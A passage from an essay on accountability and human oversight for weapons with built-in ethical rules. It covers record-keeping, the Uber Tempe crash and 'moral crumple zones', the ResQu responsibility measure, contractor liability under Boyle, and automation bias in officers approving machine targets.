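Built-in rules make it much easier to find out what happened. Suppose a drone destroys a baker's van that it has mistaken for a rocket truck. If good records were kept, investigators could learn that the software gave the van a score of 0.93 as a rocket truck, that a named officer had set the threshold at 0.9, that the map was two months old, and that nobody had overridden a refusal. Otherwise, they might have only the wreckage and a recognition program that nobody can explain.

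A record of what a machine did does not ensure that the right people answer for it. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators established from the car's data that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over.

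An officer who approves a machine's targets could end up in the same position. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) offers a way to measure how much such a person contributes. It compares the uncertainty about the final decision before and after one knows what the machine recommended. If *Z* is the decision, *A* the machine's recommendation and *H* the uncertainty in bits, the human share is:

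*H*(*Z* | *A*) / *H*(*Z*)

Suppose the machine recommends attacking half of the targets it examines. If the officer always follows it, the recommendation settles the decision and her share is zero. If she reverses one recommendation in 100, whether it was to attack or not, her share is about 8 per cent. If she reverses one in ten, it is about 47 per cent.

The measure captures an officer's influence but not the quality of their judgement, because an officer who tossed a coin each time would score 100 per cent. A low score may mean only that the machine is usually right. Still, an army could calculate the score from its logs, and a result near zero would be a reason to examine whether the officer's approval was a real check on the machine.

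Building rules into a weapon also moves some decisions from operators to programmers, such as how close to a landmark the weapon may strike. Programmers will rarely be criminally liable for those decisions.

Suing the manufacturer may not work either. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. An exact specification helps testers, but in the United States it also protects the manufacturer. That is defensible if the officials who approved the specification answer for it instead. An army that wants built-in rules to clarify responsibility should therefore require named people to sign for the constraints, the thresholds and the test results, as well as the mission. Otherwise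 the records will mostly implicate the operator, as in Arkin's responsibility advisor, where the operator's name is the last one entered.

### Deferring to the machine

Operators may also stop checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight and gave some of the students a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid.

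An ethical governor could lead to more unlawful attacks if it makes an officer less careful. Suppose that an officer working alone stops 90 of every 100 unlawful attacks. The army then adds a governor that stops 80, leaving 20 for her to catch. If she stays as careful as before, she stops 18 of those and two get through. But if she trusts the governor and stops only eight, 12 get through, compared with ten when she worked alone.

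The word "permitted" on her screen may make this more likely, since an officer in a hurry could read it as "lawful". A safer display would show refusals and missing information, such as an out-of-date map, but never show that an attack has passed.

Training helps, though a little may not be enough. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those with the least knowledge were somewhat averse to it.

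Airport X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a gun or a bomb to a real passenger's bag, which keeps the screeners alert and measures how many threats they miss. An army could test officers the same way during exercises, with no weapon connected, by mixing unlawful targets into the ones an officer is asked to approve and recording how many she stops. If she stopped all of 60 unlawful targets, the 3/*n* rule would show only that she misses fewer than about one in 20.
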